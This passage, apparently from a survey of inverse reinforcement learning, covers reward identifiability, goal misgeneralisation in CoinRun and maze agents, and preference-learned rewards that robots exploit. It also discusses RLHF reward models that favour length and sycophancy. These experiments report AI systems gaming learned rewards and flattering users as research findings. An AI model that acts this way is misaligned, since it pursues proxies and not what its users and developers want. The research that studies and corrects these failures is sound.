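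Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and a network with memory. They averaged results over 10 training runs and tested each agent on 1,000 episodes. Agents trained with the coin at the far end again ran past it when it was elsewhere. They scored almost the same when the coin was invisible, which suggests that they usually got it by accident. When the training levels placed the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20%, the agents learned to collect it wherever it was, even though they had never seen one in the left or middle of a level.

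A little variation in training is not always enough. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze. When they moved the cheese, the agent still went to the corner. They then let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around the corner during training, and tried regions of different sizes. The agent kept using the location as a guide until the region was quite large, even though the location no longer predicted exactly where the cheese would be.

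#### Which goal did the agent learn?

The claim that the CoinRun agent "wants" to go right is inferred from its behaviour, which other goals could also explain. The coin was always beside a wall, so the agent might have been heading for the wall. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable. In all 114 cases in which an agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right.

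However, the agent's critic, which estimates future reward, had learned a different goal. During training, its estimates guide the actor, which chooses actions. The researchers compared the critic's estimates on 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a coin. The coin made no discernible difference to the estimates, but they were much higher at the end of the level. When the wall was permeable, they peaked just before the agent passed through it. The actor had learned to go right, the critic had learned to value the wall, and the training reward was for the coin. An observer who saw only the training levels would have had no reason to distinguish these three goals.

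Sometimes even the designers are unsure what the right goal would be. Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. This was a mistake only if the designers cared about shape rather than colour, and the training reward was consistent with either goal.

An agent can also learn to pursue a means for its own sake. Researchers trained an agent in a game where it earned rewards by opening chests and needed one key for each. The training games had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In games with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

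An agent may learn the wrong goal even when its rewards contain enough evidence to distinguish it from the right one. Shah and colleagues trained agents to collect apples while monsters chased them. Shields gave protection but no reward. In training episodes of 25 steps, monsters were almost always present, so collecting shields was sensible. In tests of 200 steps, the agents often destroyed all the monsters but then kept collecting shields, and so collected fewer apples. They had received rewards for apples and never for shields, so a perfect reasoner could have worked out that shields were only a means. Agents trained on episodes of 100 steps, which included time without monsters, did not have this problem.

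### Rewards learned from comparisons

In the experiments that come closest to inverse reinforcement learning, the learner does not receive the true reward. A common approach is to show a person two pieces of behaviour, A and B, and ask which is better. The learner then looks for the reward that makes the answers most probable, usually with a two-option version of soft-optimal choice:

probability of preferring B = exp(R(B)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

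Here R(A) and R(B) are the total rewards of the two pieces of behaviour.

In principle, comparisons can be much more informative than demonstrations. Skalse and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons of this kind, between pieces of behaviour of any length, determine the reward of every possible transition. A single transition can be compared with doing nothing, which has a reward of 0. If people prefer the transition with probability p, its reward is log(p/(1 − p)). Potential shaping would change this probability, because the comparison includes the reward for one step without the compensation that comes at the next. But in practice, learners get only some comparisons, typically between long, fairly similar pieces of behaviour.

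Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied what happens then. They used three simulated robot tasks: reaching for a target, feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on someone's arm. Each task had a known true reward, which the researchers used to generate 52,326 comparisons. The behaviours to be compared came from an expert policy with varying amounts of random disturbance. A network learned a reward from the comparisons, and a robot then learned to maximise it. The researchers trained other robots on the true reward for comparison and averaged the results over three runs:

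| Task | Accuracy of the learned reward on new comparisons | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The learned rewards predicted new comparisons well, but the robots trained on them did badly. In all three tasks, the unsuccessful robots scored higher on the learned reward than the successful ones did, so failing to maximise it was not the problem. In the reaching task, for example, the robot folded its arm and spun very fast.

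The feeding task shows most clearly how an accompanying effect can cause this. The true reward depends on the distance between the spoon and the mouth. In nearly all the behaviours shown to the learner, the spoon approached from the front. Let x be the spoon's position along a line through the mouth, positive in front of the face and negative behind it. In front of the face, x equals the distance |x|, so the learner may infer a reward that always increases as x decreases. The robot then maximizes the learned reward by moving the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head.

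The robot caused this separation itself, since nobody moved the mouth or changed the laws of motion. While searching for the highest score, it left the region where the two measurements agreed and reached one where they differed. A guarantee that applies when the environment stays the same assumes that the learner knows how the demonstrator would behave everywhere in that environment, and a sample of roughly competent feeding does not provide that knowledge.

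Tien and colleagues also tested distractors, which are features in the network's input that had no effect on the true reward. In the reaching task, these were the angles and turning speeds of the robot's joints. Performance fell almost in proportion to the number of distractors. Removing them all improved it drastically, even though the comparisons used for training stayed the same. It also made the learned reward slightly more accurate on new comparisons, so the data contained some evidence against the distractors. The failure was therefore only partly due to unidentifiability, because the learner also made poor use of the evidence it had. Across their experiments, they found no strong link between accuracy on held-out comparisons and the robot's performance, and in some cases greater accuracy went with worse performance.

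In a follow-up, *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) built six small grid tasks for studying the same problem. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when the agent moves and settles when the agent stops. If the agent walks straight to its goal and stays there, still water is a sign of success. But an agent that learns to value still water can stand anywhere. In the other three tasks, the goal has a misleading position or colour in 90% of training cases. For example, most of the keys the agent has to fetch are yellow.

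Chen and colleagues' method asks about the behaviours whose answers it expects to reduce the learner's uncertainty most, and it puts the behaviours in a complete order instead of comparing isolated pairs. In a task with a strip of lava, it achieved an average return of 17.7, with a standard deviation of 2.0 over five runs. The ordinary method averaged 8.7, with a standard deviation of 12.8. Its results varied widely because some runs learned the right goal and others learned to value the misleading feature. In a task where the agent had to find a door, all the methods did poorly. Chen and colleagues describe the statistical evidence for their method as not particularly strong.

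### Reward models for language models

Developers of language models often use the same approach, called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a network called a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then learns to write answers that score highly. If longer answers tend to be better, length is an accompanying effect of quality, and the reward model may partly reward length itself. The language model can then raise its score by padding its answers.

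*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) describes the problem with a causal diagram. A question and its answer contain causal factors, which determine the true reward, and non-causal factors, such as length and style. An ordinary reward model can use both. The paper proposes splitting the model's internal representation of the answer into these two kinds of factors and keeping the non-causal ones out of the reward.

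Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, instead train the reward model to give the same score when an irrelevant property of the answer changes. They report less bias towards long answers and sycophancy, which is agreeing with the user regardless of the truth. In the coffee machine example, this amounts to setting the weight on noise to 0 in advance. Some readers prefer longer answers, and a reward model that ignores length is wrong for them.

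*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) describes a method that does not need a list of irrelevant properties. A language model names the qualities that should matter, such as accuracy, and researchers create pairs of answers that differ in one of them. They also add pairs that differ only in irrelevant ways, and label these as ties. Average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, rose by up to 5.4%, with a gain of 13.2% on safety questions. The new pairs supply comparisons that the original data lacked, in which one answer has more of one feature without having more of another. Their labels still depend on a judgement about which qualities matter.

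*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) comes closest to a result about identifiability. It gives theoretical guarantees for a method that isolates hidden variables free of misleading correlations and trains the reward model only on those. It also reports improvements on synthetic and text data. The guarantees depend on assumptions about how the data was generated, because comparisons alone cannot separate properties that always occur together.

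### Rewards recovered from language models

Other researchers take a language model that has already gone through this training and use inverse reinforcement learning to work out what reward it learned to pursue. *Insights from the Inverse* (2024) does this with a rule that separates good answers from bad ones by a wide margin, much like Ng and Russell's original heuristics. The recovered rewards captured the objectives of the training, but the study lists non-identifiability among their weaknesses.

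*Learning from Failures* (2025) gives special weight to cases that the learner gets wrong, and reports sharper and more stable reconstructions. It describes this as mitigating non-identifiability. Hard cases can rule out rewards that easy cases allow. But stability alone is weak evidence, because an algorithm with a strong inductive bias will return the same reward every time, whether or not that reward is correct.

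A more recent method, by Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, compares the trained model with an earlier version from before the training. Let π₀(y | x) be the probability that the earlier model gives answer y to prompt x, and π(y | x) the same probability for the trained model. If the training maximised a reward R while penalising departures from the earlier model, then

R(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

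The number β is the strength of the penalty, and Z(x) is the same for every answer to a given prompt. An answer that became more likely during training therefore has a higher reward than one that became less likely.

This is the soft-optimal formula for a choice with only one step. Since the probabilities do not determine Z(x), we can add the same number, whatever its size, to the reward of every answer to a prompt without changing the model's behaviour. By Skalse and colleagues' test, this ambiguity is harmless for choosing between answers to the same prompt, but not for deciding whether a good answer to one prompt is worth more than a good answer to another, for example when a developer is deciding which kinds of request to spend effort on.

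In tests where the true training rewards were known, the rewards that Beigi and colleagues recovered had a correlation of at least 0.89 with them. They also trained new models on the recovered rewards and compared these directly with the original trained models. The wins were within 2 percentage points of an even split, which shows that the recovered rewards are good enough for imitation. The correlation is better evidence that the recovered rewards resemble the true ones, but it can be measured only when the true rewards are known. Beigi and colleagues accept that many rewards can lead to the same policy, and they do not aim to recover the exact one.

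Beigi and colleagues aim to find out which features of an answer the model exploits to get a high score. They split the recovered reward into a sum of contributions from many features. If some features always occur together, this split can't determine which of them earns the reward, as with coffee and noise. To find the suspicious features, they add a small set of answers in which the model behaved badly but still scored well, which someone has to identify beforehand. They flag a feature if its average contribution to the reward of these answers is more than two standard deviations above its usual level.

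## Separating goal from effect by changing the environment

No amount of data from the old coffee machine can separate the weight on coffee from the weight on noise, but one change to the machine can. Suppose a mechanic silences the machine and leaves the coffee and the price of one coin as they were. Pressing the button used to be worth w_c + w_n − 1, and now it is worth w_c − 1. If the buyer is soft-optimal with a temperature of 1, each value equals the log-odds of pressing, so subtracting one from the other gives the weight on noise:

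w_n = (log-odds of pressing at the noisy machine) − (log-odds of pressing at the silent machine)

The buyer pressed on 88% of mornings at the noisy machine, which is a log-odds of 2. What the learner should conclude depends on what the buyer does next:

| Presses at the silent machine | Log-odds | w_c | w_n | What the noise was to the buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 88% | 2 | 3 | 0 | A matter of indifference |
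| 73% | 1 | 2 | 1 | Something wanted |
| 95% | 3 | 4 | −1 | A tolerated cost |

With 100 mornings at each machine, the standard error of w_n is roughly 0.4 to 0.6, and it keeps falling as the mornings accumulate.

The calculation assumes that the weight on coffee is the same for both machines, which could be false. Some buyers may take the noise as a sign that the machine is grinding fresh beans, and think less of coffee from a silent machine. The rate at which they press the button might fall to 73% even though they place no value on the noise itself. The calculation also assumes that the buyer's temperature stays the same, and that the buyer knows the machine is silent before deciding whether to press.

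A buyer who optimises perfectly and presses every morning at both machines reveals much less, only that w_c and w_c + w_n are each at least 1. The learner can learn more by also changing the price. If the buyer pays up to 3 coins at the noisy machine and up to 2 at the silent one, the noise is worth 1 coin to the buyer.

### Measuring every state with gambles

Amin and Singh use this kind of search for a turning point in a general algorithm. They assume a perfectly optimal demonstrator, a reward that depends only on the state, and an experimenter who can freely rearrange the transitions between states. The experimenter compares each state with a gamble between the best state and the worst, instead of using prices.

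To find the best state, the experimenter groups the states into pairs. In each pair, one action keeps the demonstrator where it is and the other moves it to the partner state, so the demonstrator's choice shows which of the two it prefers. Because a single environment can contain all the pairs, each experiment halves the number of candidates. The same procedure finds the worst state if the experimenter keeps the less preferred state from each pair instead of the preferred one.

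In the next stage, the demonstrator can never leave the best or the worst state once it gets there. In every other state s, it can either stay forever or take a gamble that leads to the best state with probability p and to the worst with probability 1 − p. If the worst state has reward 0 and the best has reward 1, the demonstrator gambles when p is greater than R(s) and stays when p is smaller.

The experimenter then finds R(s) by binary search. Suppose the true value is 0.7:

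| Chance of the best state | Demonstrator's choice | R(s) must lie between |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Stays | 0.5 and 1 |
| 0.75 | Gambles | 0.5 and 0.75 |
| 0.625 | Stays | 0.625 and 0.75 |
| 0.6875 | Stays | 0.6875 and 0.75 |

The searches for all the states can run at the same time in the same environment, each with its own p. The number of experiments therefore grows only in proportion to log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε is the largest error the experimenter will accept. With 1,000 states, it takes ten experiments to find the best state, ten to find the worst, and seven more to narrow each remaining state's reward to a range less than 0.01 wide.

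John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used gambles of this kind in the 1940s to give numerical utility a meaning. Here the demonstrator's movements show which option it prefers, so it does not have to answer questions about the gambles. These preferences determine the reward up to a shift and a rescaling, which no choices could reveal.

### Choosing among the available environments

Few experimenters can change an environment this freely. Someone who builds mazes for a mouse can move the walls, but cannot make a single step to the left take the mouse to the far corner. Amin and Singh also consider experimenters with such limits.

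In their grid, the agent walked to square x and may also have liked square y, which was on the way. A second maze shows that y is rewarding. A third shows that the agent prefers y when y is at most 4 steps away and x is at least 11. This gives a rough idea of how much the agent values y relative to x. If no other square has a reward and the discount factor is 0.8, choosing y at 4 steps over x at 11 means that y's reward is at least 0.8⁷, or about 21%, of x's.

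To choose mazes systematically, the experimenter tracks all the rewards that fit the behaviour so far, then picks the maze guaranteed to eliminate the largest volume of these candidates, whatever the agent does in it. Amin and Singh prove that this greedy rule needs only a logarithmic factor more experiments than the best strategy to guarantee almost the same reduction.

They tested the rule in simulation on 10 by 10 grids. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1, and the rest had none. The discount factor was 0.8, and the learner saw the agent's complete policy in each maze. The error is the largest mistake about any square, averaged over 20 simulations:

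| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| Best result from a single maze | Above 5 |
| 25 mazes, best of the non-adaptive methods | 0.97 |
| 16 mazes chosen by the greedy rule | 0.97 |
| 25 mazes chosen by the greedy rule | 0.27 |

The single-maze result overstates how well the method usually works, since it is the best the researchers found across 100 random mazes and various settings of Ng and Russell's heuristic. The difference between errors of 0.97 and 0.27 matters because the smaller rewards are only 1, so a learner with an error of 0.97 could miss one of them almost completely. The random methods seemed to stop improving, perhaps because typical random mazes provided no more information.

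### Changing the task instead of the world

An experimenter may find it easier to change what a person gains from a task than to change how the world works. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) study a person who has the same private reward θ, such as a concern for safety or courtesy, in every task. Each task adds a reward R that the learner knows, such as a bonus for parking the car, and the person acts optimally for θ + R.

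If the learner can choose the tasks, one environment is enough. In each state, the person can stay or move to a reference state whose reward is fixed at 0. The learner adjusts R(s) until the person switches actions. The number of demonstrations is proportional to log(1/ε) and does not depend on the number of states.

In a harder version of the problem, the learner does not choose the tasks. It proposes a policy for each one, and the person demonstrates only if that policy is worse than the best one by more than ε. The learner keeps an ellipsoid (a stretched sphere) of candidate rewards and proposes the policy that is best under the reward at its centre. A demonstration shows that the person's policy earns more than the learner's under the true reward, even though it earns no more under the central one. The learner can therefore discard half of the ellipsoid and draw a smaller one around the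 rest.

With d unknown weights, the number of mistakes is at most

2d(d + 1) log(4√d/ε)

For two suitably scaled weights and ε = 0.1, the limit is 48 mistakes, however many tasks there are. In the worst case, any algorithm makes a number of mistakes at least proportional to d log(1/ε).

This guarantee limits mistakes, but it does not ensure that the learner finds the reward. If every task involves a machine that makes coffee and noise together, the learner soon stops making mistakes and never finds out which of the two the person wants. It might still make a mistake if the next task involved a silent machine.

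Choosing the task rewards does not help either if the environment stays the same. Amin and colleagues show that the learner can never measure a combination of weights that contributes the same amount to every available option. At the noisy machine, the difference between the weights on coffee and noise is such a combination. The learner could raise the price or pay the buyer a bonus for each cup, but this would only change the total by a known amount.

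### When two environments are enough

A soft-optimal demonstrator reveals more in each environment, so the learner may need only two. Suppose it observes the same reward at work in environments 1 and 2, which have the same states and actions but different transition probabilities or discount factors. The formula for the reward of a soft-optimal demonstrator applies in both:

R(s, a) = τ log π₁(a | s) + V₁(s) − γ₁ Σ P₁(s′ | s, a) V₁(s′)

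R(s, a) = τ log π₂(a | s) + V₂(s) − γ₂ Σ P₂(s′ | s, a) V₂(s′)

The left sides are equal, so the right sides are too. With n states and k actions, this gives nk equations for the 2n unknown values V₁(s) and V₂(s). Once the learner knows the values for one environment, it can compute the reward.

Cao and colleagues give the exact condition for this to work. They call two environments value-distinguishing if the equation

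Φ₁(s) − γ₁ Σ P₁(s′ | s, a) Φ₁(s′) = Φ₂(s) − γ₂ Σ P₂(s′ | s, a) Φ₂(s′), for every s and a

holds only when Φ₁ or Φ₂ is constant. Each side is a potential shaping term with its sign reversed. The condition therefore means that no change to the reward, apart from adding a constant, counts as potential shaping in both environments. Shaping depends on the transition probabilities, so a change that is undetectable in one environment usually affects behaviour in the other. If the condition holds, the two policies determine the reward up to a constant.

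*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives a rank test for this condition. For each action a, the test places the matrix I − γ₁P₁ₐ next to I − γ₂P₂ₐ, then stacks the resulting pairs. The learner can identify the reward up to a constant if and only if the stacked matrix has rank 2n − 1. The rank can't reach 2n because adding a constant to the reward never changes behaviour. For three environments, the test uses a larger matrix and the required rank is 3n − 1. The method extends to any number of environments.

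Two demonstrators with the same reward and transition probabilities but different discount factors can be enough to identify the reward up to a constant. The condition for this is the same as for identifying a state-only reward from a single demonstrator, and the corridor satisfies it. When the reward could also depend on whether the walker went left or right, one soft-optimal walker left three of the six rewards free. Adding a second walker with the same rewards and temperature but a different discount factor would leave only the constant free.

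The paper also tests the condition on a grid of 100 squares. The agent moved to a random neighbouring square instead of making its intended move 20% of the time in one environment and 40% of the time in the other. This difference satisfied the condition, and the recovered reward matched the true one up to a constant.

#### Things the demonstrator cannot influence

Some rewards cannot be identified however many environments the learner observes. Suppose part of the state, such as the weather, changes by itself and depends neither on the demonstrator's actions nor on the rest of the state. The paper proves that the learner then cannot identify the full reward, even up to a constant, from any number of demonstrators. For example, a person may love sunshine, but their actions don't affect the weather, so their choices don't reveal this preference.

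The learner may still be able to predict behaviour. In a version of the grid with random wind, demonstrators in four environments with different wind patterns revealed as much about the reward as demonstrators of this kind could. The recovered reward was wrong, but a policy trained on it was optimal under a new wind pattern. In general, a reward learned from two environments is safe to use in a third if observing a demonstrator there would not rule out any more candidate rewards. This result would not cover an environment in which the person could control the wind.

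### Environments that are barely different

The rank condition is either met or not met, and it assumes that the learner knows each policy exactly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) show in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* how misleading it can be to rely on the condition being met when the learner has only a sample of behaviour.

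Their example has a good state with reward 1 and a bad state with reward 0. In the first environment, the agent lands in the bad state 75% of the time whatever it does. In the second, it lands there 25% of the time, except that one action in the bad state raises that chance by a small amount β. The two environments pass the rank test for every β above zero. But when β is tiny, the agent has almost no control over where it goes in either environment, so it acts almost at random.

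A reward with the opposite sign explains such behaviour nearly as well as the true one. An agent that used this reversed reward in a third environment, where its actions mattered, would lose about 4.8 points of value. For comparison, staying in the good state for ever is worth 10.

The same thing would happen with coffee if the mechanic made the machine only 1% quieter and the buyer's enjoyment of the noise were proportional to its volume. The learner would then have two equations, one for w_c + w_n and one for w_c + 0.99w_n, which in principle determine both weights. But the two log-odds would differ by only a hundredth of w_n, so the learner would need about 10,000 times as many mornings as it would with a fully silent machine.

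Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore replace the yes-or-no test with a measure of how different the environments are, based on the angles between the sets of reward changes that each environment leaves undetectable. If the angles are large enough, a policy optimized for a reward that approximately explains both demonstrators will perform well under any transition probabilities.

A learner can also choose the environments that provide the most information about the reward. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, measure the information in an environment by how much a change in each reward weight would change the demonstrator's best policy there. Their algorithm first tries every available environment to get a rough estimate of the reward, then repeatedly chooses the environment that is most informative about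 the weights with the least certain estimates.

The researchers tested this on sets of 100 random mazes, each with 49 squares and three possible goals. A version that skipped the initial round performed as well after 20 demonstrations as a learner that simply cycled through the mazes did after 100. When all the environments in a set gave the same information about the reward, choosing between them brought no benefit.

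The algorithm often picked mazes in which walls blocked every goal. With nothing to aim for, the demonstrator wandered at random, which showed that all the squares it could reach had the same reward. An empty coffee machine is useful for the same reason. If the buyer presses the button anyway, the learner gets evidence about whether the buyer wants the noise.

Villin and colleagues prove that the error in the available environments shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. Other environments may have a further error from combinations of weights that none of the available environments can measure. Only a wider choice of environments reduces this further error, however many demonstrations there are.

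### When another player is part of the environment

The learner can sometimes vary the environment by changing its own behaviour. Suppose rangers patrol the north of a reserve on half of all days and never patrol the south. A poacher goes north on only 27% of days. If a is the value of the animals in the north, b the value of those in the south, and c the poacher's dislike of meeting rangers, a soft-optimal poacher with a temperature of 1 satisfies

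a − b − 0.5c = log(0.27/0.73) ≈ −1

The two areas may be equally good, with c = 2, or the north may have fewer animals, with c = 0. If the rangers stop patrolling the north for a while, a poacher with c = 2 will go there on half of all days, while one with c = 0 will still go there on 27%. The difference matters to the rangers because patrols deter only the poacher with c = 2.

*Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi, 2026) studies this kind of problem in general. A leader commits to a policy, which may be random, and a soft-optimal follower responds to it. Under a fixed policy, the follower's choices depend only on its rewards averaged over the leader's actions. The paper proves that in some games, a learner who sees responses to just one policy cannot guarantee more than a one-half probability of avoiding a serious mistake, even with unlimited data.

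Their algorithm instead chooses the leader's policies to learn as much as possible about the follower's reward. The leader's resulting loss shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√K after K observations, which is close to the best rate any method can guarantee. Over 50 runs of a simulated anti-poaching task, the algorithm did on average about as well as or better than the other methods, including one that changed patrols at random.

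These results assume that the follower responds only to the current policy. A poacher who realised that the rangers were experimenting might avoid the north for a while to keep them wasting patrols there.

### When both effects belong to the same state

In the original coffee example, the buyer ends up in one of two states: having left with a cup after hearing the noise, or having left with the coin. Even an experimenter with complete control over the transitions between these states could not separate the weight on the coffee from the weight on the noise, because every gamble that leads to the coffee also leads to the noise. Amin and Singh's algorithm would measure exactly how much the buyer values leaving with a cup after hearing the noise, but this value is the sum of the two weights minus the price.

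To separate the goal from the effect, the experimenter needs a new kind of outcome. The silent machine makes it possible to have a cup without having heard the noise. Similarly, moving the coin in CoinRun made it possible for the agent to reach the coin without reaching the end of the level.

If the noise comes one step after the coffee, the two already belong to different states, so changing the transitions is enough to separate them. The mechanic only has to delay the noise, not prevent it. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the cleaning cycle now starts seven steps after the coffee instead of one. At the moment of buying, the noise then counts for about 0.48 of its full value, down from 0.9. A buyer who wants only the coffee still presses on 88% of mornings, while one who wants only the noise now presses on 64%. The learner now has two different equations, one for each delay.

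The weights may not carry over to new outcomes, but the learner can check this with one more machine. Suppose the buyer presses on 88% of mornings at the noisy machine and 73% at the silent one, which implies weights of 2 on coffee and 1 on noise. A machine that makes the noise but no coffee should then be worth 0, which is 1 for the noise minus 1 for having to press, so the buyer should press half the time. If they press on only 27% of mornings, the noise is worth nothing by itself and they like it only when it comes with coffee.

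In that case, noise has no single weight. Removing it from the old machine lowers the machine's value to the buyer by 1, while adding it to an empty machine changes nothing. The learner can still describe the buyer completely by giving the combination of coffee and noise its own weight, but the number of machines needed grows quickly with the number of effects. If the values of ten effects add up, eleven well-chosen machines determine all their weights, assuming that walking away is worth 0 and the learner doesn't know how much the buyer minds the price. If every combination can have its own value, the learner needs 2¹⁰ = 1,024 machines.

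### Blocking one effect at a time

Compagno proposes a similar experiment, which he calls interference, for finding out what someone intends. The experimenter prevents one effect of an action and observes whether the person keeps acting "with the same frequency". For example, to test whether people practise sport to win medals, one could bar a random half of them from competitions. If they practise as much as the others, medals were not among their reasons.

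An effect in the middle of a causal chain is harder to test, because blocking it also blocks the effects that follow from it. In Compagno's model of sport, preventing weight loss would also prevent the fitness that results from it, so this could not show which of them the person was after. He suggests blocking the fitness instead, by imposing a diet without protein. If people still practise sport, they were not doing it for fitness or anything that follows from it.

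Interventions like these can have effects of their own. To test whether people practise sport in order to live longer, Compagno imagines forcing them to smoke. Smoking also makes people short of breath, so they might give up sport even if they never cared about living longer. A learner who uses existing data on smokers and non-smokers also has to allow for other differences between them, such as age.

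The direction of the change also matters, because only a fall in how often people act suggests that they wanted the blocked effect. Compagno treats any significant change as evidence that they intended it. But the buyer pressed more often at the silent machine (95% of mornings) than at the noisy one (88%) because they disliked the noise.

Another objection concerns people with two reasons, each of which would be enough. Suppose the buyer has a weight of 2 on coffee and 2 on noise, and the price is 1 coin:

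| What the machine provides | Value of pressing | A perfect optimiser presses | A soft-optimal buyer presses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee and noise | 3 | Always | 95% |
| Coffee only | 1 | Always | 73% |
| Noise only | 1 | Always | 73% |
| Neither | −1 | Never | 27% |

If the buyer is a perfect optimiser, removing the noise alone doesn't change the buyer's behaviour, and neither does removing the coffee alone. Testing one effect at a time therefore suggests that neither is a reason for pressing, although together they are the buyer's only reasons. A similar problem arises in philosophical theories of causation. If two fires would each have burned down a house, the house would still have burned down if one of them had been absent, but not if both had been.

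The experimenter can correct the mistake by blocking both effects together, which makes the buyer stop. Raising the price to 3 coins also works, because pressing is then worth 1 with both effects and −1 with only one, so blocking either effect makes the buyer stop. The experimenter can recover both weights by finding the highest price the buyer will pay at each machine, which is 4 coins for both effects and 2 for each alone.

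A soft-optimal buyer does not cause this problem, because their buying frequency falls from 95% to 73% when either effect disappears. But a person who buys coffee out of habit may behave like the perfect optimiser in the table. If they keep buying after an effect disappears, that is weak evidence that they did not care about it.

### Asking about hypothetical cases

Building a new machine takes time, and some experiments would be harmful or impossible. The learner could instead ask the buyer, "Would you still pay a coin if the machine were silent?" Each question replaces an experiment, and a series of questions about different prices can replace a binary search.

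Economists have long used questions to find out what people value. Amin and Singh describe queries about whether the reward for an action in a certain state is at least some amount b, and contrast them with their own approach, which relies on behaviour alone. Amin and colleagues also note that their techniques are similar to the economists' but don't use answers to questions.

Questions can cover situations the person has never faced, but the learner then depends on the answers being honest and accurate. A buyer who has used the noisy machine for ten years may not know how they would feel about a silent one. If the machine's owner is asking, the buyer might also understate what they would pay, hoping to keep the price down.

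Some false answers do less damage than others. Suppose the buyer would pay up to 3 coins for coffee with noise and 2 for coffee in silence. If they understate both amounts by one coin, they answer 2 and 1, and the learner still infers that the noise is worth 1 coin to them. But if they are embarrassed about liking the noise, they may answer 3 in both cases, and the learner will wrongly conclude that the buyer is indifferent to it.

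An answer is also behaviour, and people can have several reasons for giving it. A learner that believes the answer assumes that the buyer knows the truth and wants to tell it. The learner can test this assumption by building a few of the machines it asked about and comparing what the buyer does with what they said.

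## Separating goal from effect by assumption

A learner that cannot change the machine or question the buyer can still arrive at one pair of weights by adding an assumption. The buyer presses on 88% of mornings, so w_c + w_n = 3. Four common assumptions divide this total as follows:

| Assumption | Weight on coffee | Weight on noise |
|---|---|---|
| The sum of squared weights is as small as possible | 1.5 | 1.5 |
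| The sum of absolute weights is as small as possible | Any number from 0 to 3 | The rest |
| As few weights as possible differ from zero | 3 or 0 | 0 or 3 |
| The weights come from independent normal distributions with mean 0 and variances of 4 and 1 | 2.4 | 0.6 |

Minimising the sum of squares favours equal shares, because 1.5² + 1.5² = 4.5 while 3² + 0² = 9. The absolute weights add up to 3 for every split without a negative weight, so the second rule accepts all of these splits but excludes the buyer with weights of 10 and −7, whose absolute weights add up to 17. The third rule ends in a tie. As before, the normal distributions divide the total in proportion to their variances.

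All these pairs predict the 88% exactly, so the split comes only from the assumption. None of the four rules gives the noise a negative weight here, although many coffee drinkers dislike noise. A learner that expected this dislike could centre its normal distributions on 3 for coffee and −1 for noise. With the same variances as before, it would infer weights of 3.8 and −0.8.

### Simplicity and the choice of units

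Regularisation, which penalises large weights, is standard in machine learning because it discourages a model from fitting noise in its data. It is a poor way to infer which of two coinciding effects someone wants, partly because the answer depends on the units in which the effects are measured.

Suppose the machine and the buyer are the same as before, but the learner now counts the two beeps that make up the noise, so that w_c + 2w_n = 3. Minimizing the sum of squared weights now gives coffee a weight of 0.6 and each beep a weight of 1.2, so the noise accounts for 2.4 of the total instead of 1.5. Minimizing the sum of absolute weights assigns the entire total to the noise.

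*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) analyses a similar problem in regression, where a core feature matters for the prediction and a spurious feature only accompanies it. The paper links the simplicity of the spurious feature to the largest eigenvalue of its covariance, which is roughly how much the feature varies along its main direction. Counting beeps increases this variation for the noise feature. The paper also proves that relying on a spurious feature can improve predictions on new data of the same kind, so a test at the old machine would not reveal the mistake.

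Counting non-zero weights avoids the problem of units. This rule is reasonable if the learner has grounds to think the demonstrator cares about only a few things, but it gives no basis for choosing between two coinciding effects. It also helps less if the learner must infer how rational the demonstrator is.

Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, note that researchers have not agreed on how to choose one reward from the set that fits the observed behavior. They study rewards that may change over time, which makes the ambiguity worse, and propose two kinds of simplicity as criteria for choosing.

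The first is to change the reward as seldom as possible. The algorithm works backwards from the last step, extending each interval for as long as a single reward can explain the behaviour, then starting a new one. This provably gives the smallest possible number of changes. The second is to build the reward from as few features as possible when the learner has to discover the features itself. In several grid tasks, the resulting rewards were easier to interpret and transferred better than those of existing methods.

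Neither kind of simplicity would determine whether the coffee buyer wants coffee or noise. The buyer's preferences could be constant in either case. A learner looking for the fewest features would merge coffee and noise into one, since a single feature describes every purchase. Merging them avoids assuming a distinction that the data don't show, but it is unclear how the merged feature applies to a silent machine, which provides coffee without noise.

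### Starting from a distribution over rewards

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that behaviour usually contains too little information to single out one reward. Their learner therefore starts from a prior over all rewards and updates it on the demonstrator's choices, using the Boltzmann-rational model. Ramachandran and Amir suggest different priors for different problems. Applied to the weights on coffee and noise, they have these effects:

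| Prior | When they suggest it | Effect on the split |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform between two limits | The learner knows nothing else | All splits within the limits stay equally probable |
| Normal | Most rewards are negligible | Equal shares are the most probable |
| Laplace, with a sharp peak at 0 | Most rewards are negligible | All non-negative splits are equally probable |
| Beta, with peaks at the lowest and highest reward | A few states are goals and the rest are not | With limits of 0 and 3, all the credit tends to go to one effect |

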